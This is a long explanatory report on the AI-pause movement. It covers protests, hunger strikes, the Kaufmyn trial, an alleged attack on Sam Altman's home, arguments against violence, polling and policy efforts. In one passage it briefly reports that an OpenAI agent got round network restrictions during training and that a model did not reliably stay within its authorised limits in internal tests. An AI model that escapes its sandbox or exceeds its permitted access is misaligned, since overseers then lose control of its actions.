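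These safeguards protect PauseAI's message better than they protect a law. Someone who wanted to weaken MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would work on its exemptions while praising the pause, and PauseAI would have to rely on policy organisations to notice. PauseAI also doesn't fully control its name, because PauseAI US is independent. One reader warned that the public will credit and blame each group for what the other does, whatever disclaimers they publish.

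### Keeping both parties

PauseAI tries to stay out of party politics. It avoids partisan language, and the panellists at its Brussels conference came from four political families. In the United States, the cause has supporters on both the left and the right. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They had all endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy, which is much easier to agree on than a halt.

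Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump have backed political funds that attack "doomers", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says spending by both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it.

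Africanews expects Anthropic to face tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. Campaigners will want to work with whichever party listens, but the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, which usually requires many senators from both parties. A Republican president would also have to negotiate any treaty before January 2029.

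## Civil disobedience, hunger strikes and violence

A treaty could take years of lobbying, and some campaigners expect superintelligence to arrive first. If everyone may die before lobbying succeeds, they have to ask what else they would be justified in doing. Members of the movement have chained doors shut, refused food and shouted at executives. Prosecutors also accuse a man who feared extinction, but belonged to none of the groups, of trying to murder Sam Altman.

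### The case for breaking the law

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that civil disobedience can be justified even in a fairly just democracy. He thought the wrong must be serious and clear, and that the protesters should normally have tried legal appeals in good faith and failed.

Campaigners who favour breaking the law say that AI meets these conditions because nothing could be more serious than extinction, there may be only a few years left, and the companies ignored the 2023 open letter. Experts' estimates of the danger differ too widely for it to be clear in Rawls's sense. The lack of consent is clearer, because people can see that nobody asked them, whatever they think of the risk.

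The claim that ordinary methods have failed is harder to accept. When Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, PauseAI was less than two years old and few politicians had heard from a single voter about AI. Companies had rejected a request, but governments had not yet faced much public pressure. Rawls allowed that in extreme cases people need not try every legal method first, and a shortage of time could make this such a case. But that argument depends on superintelligence being close, and campaigners disagree about whether it is.

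PauseAI keeps its protests lawful mainly because it thinks breaking the law would fail. According to the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reproduced, Fournes called direct action, such as climate protesters gluing themselves to roads, "extremely counterproductive". He predicted "an immune response" from the public and said AI companies would dismiss campaigners as criminals. Elmore, whose American group has the same rule, told Goldman that she wanted "democratic change through democratic means". She vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's message so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

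A group that wants governments to bind companies by law also looks inconsistent if it breaks the law itself. Martin Luther King answered that charge in 1963 from jail in Birmingham, Alabama. He wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law openly and accepts the penalty shows respect for law. His answer works for protesters who meet those conditions, but it doesn't address Fournes's worry that the public will dislike them.

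### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over this disagreement. On its website, as quoted by Morgan, the new group claims that peaceful movements can succeed "quickly when a large enough group of people cooperate". Some evidence supports this. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. But those campaigns mostly aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, and the successful ones were usually huge, while Stop AI's press conferences attract about 20 people. Chenoweth later noticed that almost no campaign failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people.

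On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that police told them they could keep protesting on a public pavement a few feet away. Prosecutors said the protesters refused to move. It was a Saturday, so the blockade probably interrupted little work, and its value lay in publicity and a possible trial.

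Stop AI was looking forward to a trial, which it said would be the first time that "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked on stage during an event in San Francisco and handed Altman a subpoena to testify. A court cancelled the subpoena the following month.

### The trial and the necessity defence

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, she said before the trial that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm.

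In California, a defendant who uses the necessity defence must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary. Protesters rarely succeed with it. In a 1991 case about protesters who had disrupted a tax office, a federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. That ruling did not bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn, but the difficulty it identified applies to her. Even a juror who believed that AI might kill everyone could doubt that locking one door for part of a Saturday would prevent it, and could conclude that she had the legal alternative of protesting on the pavement.

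The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for the defence. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four charges, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. According to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, David Krueger, who runs a non-profit loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said the jurors had rejected the necessity defence. Judge Michael Begert therefore seems to have let them consider that defence, which many protesters are not allowed to use.

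Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of what Mishaan called "first amendment issues". He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines or do 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August 2026.

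District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Published accounts do not suggest that the blockade hurt anyone, though a chained door could be dangerous in a fire. Krueger thought Kaufmyn might be remembered as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is generous, because Parks broke the segregation rule she opposed, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. Parks's arrest also set off a boycott that tens of thousands of people kept up for over a year, while only one news outlet came to Stop AI's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial was due to start.

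Kaufmyn was the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Supporters describe Kaufmyn as the first person jailed for it, but Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter had already been in the same county's jail in December 2025, accused of violating an order to keep away from OpenAI.

Since the conviction, Stop AI has also begun protesting outside City Hall because, in Kaufmyn's words, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI would agree with her, but San Francisco's legislators could not impose the international ban that Stop AI wants.

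### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He had delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything in his power to end the race. Within days, Michaël Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Thubron reported in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that Trazzi made a smaller request, asking Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped.

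Neither company responded publicly during the strikes, according to Morgan, although *The Verge* and *Business Insider* covered them. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

A hunger strike on a public pavement need not break any law, and it harms only the striker. It also shows more commitment than an email. But it puts pressure on the target only if he or the public cares what happens to the striker. Gandhi, who fasted often, thought that a person should fast against someone who loved him and not against a tyrant. Reichstadter believed that Amodei was knowingly gambling with everyone's life, so he had little reason to expect Amodei to give way to save his. Trazzi's request was better suited to a hunger strike, because Hassabis could have agreed to it without stopping any work until his rivals stopped theirs.

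### Interrupting the industry's events

Pull The Plug, the London group that works mainly on present harms, favours direct action that is disruptive but brief. Some of its members came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads. In September 2026 a member climbed on a chair at a crowded AI conference in London, where people from OpenAI and Amazon were speaking. She told the audience the "best case" was that the men in charge of the technology were "completely incompetent". Her speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the *Washington Post* reported on it.

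That is a lot of attention for a group of about 300 people to get from a few minutes' work. Fournes's warning probably applies less to interruptions, because they mainly annoy people in the industry, while a blocked road annoys drivers who have nothing to do with AI. But likes come mostly from people who already sympathise, so they don't show how everyone else reacted.

### Threats and an attempted firebombing

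Stop AI's other co-founder, Sam Kirchner, disappeared in November 2025. That autumn the group had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently thought this was a retreat. Hall says Kirchner hit him during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. The group expelled Kirchner, then warned OpenAI and the police that he might be dangerous.

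Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place, but no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, so these accusations rest on other people's accounts. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch and to tell him that the group cared about him.

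Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco in April 2026, setting a gate alight, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) says he warned in his writings of "impending extinction".

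Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he had been advocating peaceful measures against AI and that he was in a mental health crisis. Courthouse News reports that he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February, and that a prosecutor complained about receiving a mostly blacked-out medical report.

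At a hearing in July, Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said she was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A preliminary hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

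PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member. But he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI found 34 messages from him over two years, none with an explicit call for violence. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could also have referred to peaceful campaigning. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he posted nothing more.

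That reply protected the forum, but if the charges are true, it evidently did not change his mind. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made the group's work more important, because that work could "give people something other than violence to do". She may be right about people who are desperate to act, but the cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama are not encouraging, since Kirchner had helped to set up the peaceful alternative and Moreno-Gama knew about it.

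### Does the argument imply violence?

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really believed the extinction argument would turn to violence, so campaigners must be either dangerous or insincere. The inference goes like this:

1. AI developers are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. A person may use violence to defend others from a deadly threat if nothing milder would work.
3. Violence against developers would make the catastrophe less likely.
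4. Therefore violence against developers is justified.

The case for activism includes only the first of these claims. Nearly everyone in the movement accepts that claim but rejects the conclusion. Someone can do this by disputing how claim 2 applies to AI or by denying claim 3.

Most people accept claim 2 when a gunman is about to shoot. An AI executive's case is different because his company may build a dangerous system years from now, with the help of thousands of others, and the system may or may not kill anyone. Competing firms may also build it anyway. The usual rules about defending others require that the threat be immediate and that the violence would stop it.

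A common reply is that murder is wrong however much good would come of it. But many philosophers who believe in such moral limits also think they no longer apply when enough lives are at stake, and extinction would kill everyone. Even these philosophers don't usually think a private person may set the limits aside because of a guess. If a rule allowed violence by anyone who felt sure enough, it would also allow somebody convinced that superintelligence would prevent 60 million deaths a year to attack campaigners for a halt as a deadly threat.

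Claim 3 is also very hard to believe. Several companies in at least two countries are developing frontier AI, and none depends on one person. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within days most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which offered to hire them. If they had gone, they would have continued the same research there. An attack would also give companies a reason to become more secretive, but campaigners want inspectors to see what the companies are doing.

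Violence would be worst of all for a treaty. Governments would have to be willing to be seen agreeing with the movement, and employees would have to keep warning the public about their own companies. The invented figures used earlier for a volunteer's worth show how much even a small setback could matter. There, a treaty cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If an attack lowered the chance of that treaty by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be:

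0.0001 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 40,000 lives

Relying on this calculation alone would be a mistake, because someone with different guesses could make it favour violence. If only expected lives counted, killing one person would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8 billion. Nobody could measure an effect that small or even tell whether it was positive, so a frightened person could convince himself that almost any act was justified. This is a good practical reason to treat the ban on violence as a fixed rule rather than redo the calculation in each case.

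### Force used by states

Yudkowsky is the writer critics most often accuse of encouraging violence. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an international agreement to shut down large training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike. He has since said repeatedly that he was describing action by states, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work.

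A person can consistently support the enforcement article in MIRI's draft treaty and condemn the attack on Altman's home, because state force differs from private violence. Nearly everyone lets the police use force that they would not allow a neighbour to use. A government can announce its rules in advance, so that others know how to avoid being attacked, and can be held accountable for its decisions afterwards. States acting together could also halt AI everywhere, which no private attacker could do.

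Force can still do harm when states use it to enforce a treaty. A strike on a data centre could kill the people who work there, and if their government had never signed the treaty, its citizens would have had no say in the rules. Supporters of enforcement therefore have to defend it on its merits, and not just point out that governments would be the ones doing it.

### Whether talk of doom is to blame

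Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who warned that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people, thinks the movement shares responsibility for such attacks. She told Goldman that if well-known figures keep warning that everyone will soon die, nobody should be surprised when a listener resorts to "extreme action". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore stresses how little time is left, though she accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. She argues that the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 should have been a warning.

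Mauro Lubrano, who warned against lumping campaigners together with extremists, recommends engaging with the campaigners. He thinks the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them. In the autumn of 2026 he said more anti-AI violence was "quite likely", particularly if the authorities ignored demands for accountability and democratic control of AI. His account implies that governments should respond to campaigners' warnings, whereas Weiss-Blatt's implies that campaigners should tone them down.

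Neither account fully explains the known cases. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings used the language of extinction, which supports Weiss-Blatt, but if he was psychotic, it is hard to say how much the language contributed. Other recent violence had different motives. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for a data centre. In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. If campaigners stopped talking about extinction, these other grievances would remain.

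Campaigners could not drop the warning without giving up their cause, and if it is true, people need to hear it. But they can choose how to word it. Krueger said before Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging people to take non-violent action, but everyone knows that the law lets people use force against a gunman. The comparison suggests an immediate threat, which claim 2 requires but AI development has not so far posed.

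### The radical flank effect

Some activists accept that disruptive protest makes them unpopular but think it still helps the cause. They hope for a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups increase support for its moderate ones. The effect could also be negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about climate change. Everyone in an experiment read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group's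 tactics and its aims were moderate or radical.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI activism, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI seem less radical, but its demand for a permanent ban alone would not.

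Markus Ostarek and colleagues found similar evidence from a real protest. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers did not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so something else may have caused the increase in support.

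Extreme tactics may hurt the group that uses them. In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported experiments in which actions such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the protesters' own movement, because observers identified less with the protesters. These results are compatible with those of the 2022 experiments if people can tell the groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments could do so easily because they had just read a description of each group.

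Groups in the AI movement are easier to confuse with one another. Most people have heard of none of them, two have nearly the same name, and many people may first hear of any of them through news of an arrest or an attack. None of the experiments involved AI, and they measured survey responses, not how legislators voted. They also don't justify hurting anyone, even if an attack would make PauseAI look moderate by comparison.

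Elmore has some experience of this outside an experiment. She was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. When she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the suspect.

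## What the campaigns have achieved

Elmore flew to Washington to persuade Congress, but by late November 2026 it had not passed a law to halt or slow frontier AI. That year, many voters grew worried about AI, several company heads called for a slower pace, and the American and Chinese presidents began discussing AI safety. It is hard to tell how much of this campaigners caused.

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

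A campaign can claim a change only if the change would not have happened without it. Nobody can run 2026 again without the marches, so the evidence has to be indirect. It would help to find that:

- a decision-maker said the campaign had changed their mind, especially if admitting this was embarrassing;
- the decision copied something that only the campaigners had asked for;
- politicians changed more in places where volunteers had been active than in similar places where they had not;
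- the change came after the campaigning and before any other obvious cause, such as an accident.

Researchers have compared places in this way for other movements. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some areas. In 2013 the economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported that areas with good weather had bigger rallies, gave Republicans more votes in 2010, and had representatives who voted more conservatively in Congress. Rain does not depend on local politics, so the rallies themselves probably caused these differences.

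Emails can also influence how legislators vote. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a ban on smoking at work. Those who got the emails were more likely to vote for the ban.

Both results are encouraging for PauseAI, but hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, while the largest AI marches have drawn hundreds. Supporting a smoking ban is also a much smaller step for a legislator than supporting a halt to AI. PauseAI could test whether its own lobbying works by choosing a hundred constituencies, writing to the politicians in a random half of them, and comparing what politicians in the two groups later say and sign.

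### Fear of extinction and support for a halt

Pollsters repeatedly surveyed Americans about AI in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

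In a survey for Politico, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, combines all three groups, although people who see a moderate risk may not be very afraid.

Support for a halt depends much more on the question asked. The most favourable result, covered in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Two other polls, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), were about a slowdown rather than a halt.

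| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters; published in early September | A plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks, or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
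| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | How fast AI should develop | Slow down, but very few for a complete stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide; published 30 September | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

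These results are more consistent than they look. People who would like AI to slow down probably choose "pause" when the only alternative is to continue, but "slow down" when a pollster offers it. Few want AI to stop with no condition for restarting. So roughly a third of Americans seem to prefer PauseAI's kind of halt to a slowdown, and many more would accept it over doing nothing.

Answers about China also depend on the wording. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, and 73% chose safety. CBS News asked for a view on each, and most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, so politicians can cite a majority for either position.

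Fear of extinction has probably grown since the movement began. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll that asked about a threat to survival, the figure was 73%. The true rise may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a threat to survival is a looser phrase than extinction.

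Support for a pause has not grown in the same way. According to Roussel and colleagues, about 60% of Americans backed the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when PauseAI had barely started. The majority that dislikes the present pace was there before the campaigners, so they did not create it. Even after the summer's events, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March.

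### Agreement without votes

Politicians can ignore what a majority thinks about an issue if that majority votes on other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Respondents could call any number of issues very important, so 44% overstates how many would choose a candidate because of AI.

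A popular policy may win a candidate few votes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 48% of voters want a pause and 31% oppose one, as in the Politico poll, and one in fifty on each side would switch their vote over it. A candidate who backs a pause gains 0.96% of the vote and loses 0.62%, a net gain of about a third of a percentage point. An industry-funded advertising campaign could easily lose the candidate more votes than that. If one in ten supporters of a pause would switch, and still only one in fifty opponents, the net gain rises to more than four points, enough to decide many close elections. Campaigners would therefore gain more by making existing supporters care about the issue than by persuading new people to agree.

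Data centres already have some political force as an issue. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked it when political leaders supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in the November elections opposed them in their own communities. Most local measures to restrict them passed. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

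These legal victories are real, but they concern noise, water and electricity bills rather than existential risk. People can vote against building sites, which they can see, but have not yet had the chance to vote on a training run.

### The companies slow down a little

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised to do the same and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

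In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

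For a few weeks OpenAI was doing something close to what the 2023 letter asked for. But it decided by itself when to stop and will decide when to resume, and no rival or government is bound to do the same.

Protest explains little of this. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure of its own systems, and a company that cannot control its agents has commercial and legal reasons to stop them whether or not anyone protests. Amodei's essay came within days of Coxon's resignation, and The Blaze attributes the essay to the warnings from current and former Anthropic employees. Its title is also nearly the same as that of the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Stop The AI Race had asked Amodei for a conditional promise to stop, and he did not give it.

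Campaigners may have had an effect through laboratory staff. Coxon and his colleagues expressed the same worry that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about twenty years ago, so the movement's ideas reached the laboratories even if the marches had no effect there. The marches might also have made employees feel less alone when they spoke, but someone would have to ask them to know. The reasons Common Dreams quotes come from inside the industry. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI killing everyone.

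The best evidence that a campaign directly influenced a company is a smaller case from Britain. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the government's AI Security Institute test it. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by 63 politicians, accusing DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. A couple of months later, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, keeping the promise it had earlier broken. It might have done so without the letter, though, and giving testers early access does not stop a company from building a model.

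Some of the 63 politicians later spoke in a December 2025 parliamentary debate on AI safety that the branch had proposed. The branch sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches, so it clearly influenced what Parliament heard. But such debates do not decide on laws, and other efforts drew less interest. One reader recalled the organiser saying that only one or two MPs came to the branch's film screening in Parliament.

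### A bill, an accord and a president who refuses

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to putting the movement's demands into American law. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could face 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements.

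Summaries of the bill define superintelligence differently. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines it as AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could overpower humanity. MeriTalk says it includes systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under MeriTalk's definition, the permanent ban would also cover AGI, making it nearly as strict as Stop AI's demand.

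The bill has made little progress. MeriTalk says it was introduced on 3 September, but Common Dreams called it "soon to be introduced" about a week later, and the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Africanews expects Democrats to lead the next Congress, and Casar wanted them to make the bill a top priority if they won. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

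Campaigners seem to have influenced the content of Sanders's bill more than its timing. His office justified the bill with the summer's incidents, which probably explain why it came when it did. Sanders could have asked for inspections or fines, but he chose a pause with a condition for restarting, a ban on superintelligence and a search for a treaty, all of which campaigners had been requesting for years. Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill.

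Other members of Congress want less than a ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten House members from both parties who asked their leaders to speed up existing bills on AI oversight. It also describes an order Trump signed in June, under which developers can voluntarily show new models to the government before release.

Trump has refused to go beyond voluntary measures. He said of AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." A week later he signed an accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it does not require any company to slow down.

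He also told his officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. This is awkward for campaigners, because officials may now mistake a demand to ban superintelligence for a demand to ban every chatbot.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, although Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described a later dialogue as their first on AI. The main result of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

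Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Campaigners had rallied five days earlier for a treaty banning superintelligence, but they did not get one. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

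The Chinese side gave a broader account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI always under human control. That is close to the campaigners' language, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes the planned next step only as an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. During his visit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people had to be careful with it.

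The military understanding would not prevent either country from training a superintelligence. It also originated before the protests, in President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists those controls among the remaining disputes. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

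An optimist could see these talks as the small first steps that Scher and colleagues recommended. Neither side has put its promises in writing, so nobody can check them, and the talks are useful mainly as practice in making promises about AI.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent for a movement against a race between superpowers. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and polls often found more than 70% in favour. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against a candidate who supported it.

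The freeze never happened, and its supporters evidently based their votes on other issues. Yet Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Some historians give the movement part of the credit, while others give most of it to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending.

Restraint was possible because each side could already destroy the other, so having a few hundred fewer missiles barely weakened it. Each could also count many of the other's missiles from space. Neither condition holds well for AI, because both governments still think being ahead is very valuable, and software is much harder to count. The first condition could be met if leaders came to believe that a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else.

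### Europe's block on genetically modified crops

Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, though it had passed no law against them. Each crop needed approval, and several governments, under pressure from voters, refused to give it until there were stricter rules on labelling. Supermarkets helped by taking modified ingredients off their shelves.

One advantage the crop campaigners had over AI campaigners was that crops needed government approval, so governments could stop a crop by doing nothing. American companies need no permit to train an AI model, so someone has to act to stop them. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse this by requiring federal approval before a company could deploy advanced AI.

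The other was that shoppers gave up nothing they valued, since ordinary maize cost and tasted about the same. People who use AI at work would notice if it stopped improving. Under most proposals for a halt they would keep today's models, so they would lose less than critics suggest, but they would still give up improvements they can imagine wanting.

Europe's block on modified crops also did not stop farmers in the Americas from planting more of them every year. That mattered little to Europeans who only wanted to avoid eating them, but a ban on AI that applied only in Europe would not protect Europeans from extinction.

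### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The agreement is probably the most successful environmental treaty ever made. Every UN member has joined it, and governments later tightened it into a near-total ban.

The public helped early on, when American shoppers turned against spray cans in the 1970s, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But the treaty limiting CFCs became much easier to sign once DuPont, the largest manufacturer, backed international limits in 1986. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would create a market for them while binding its competitors too.

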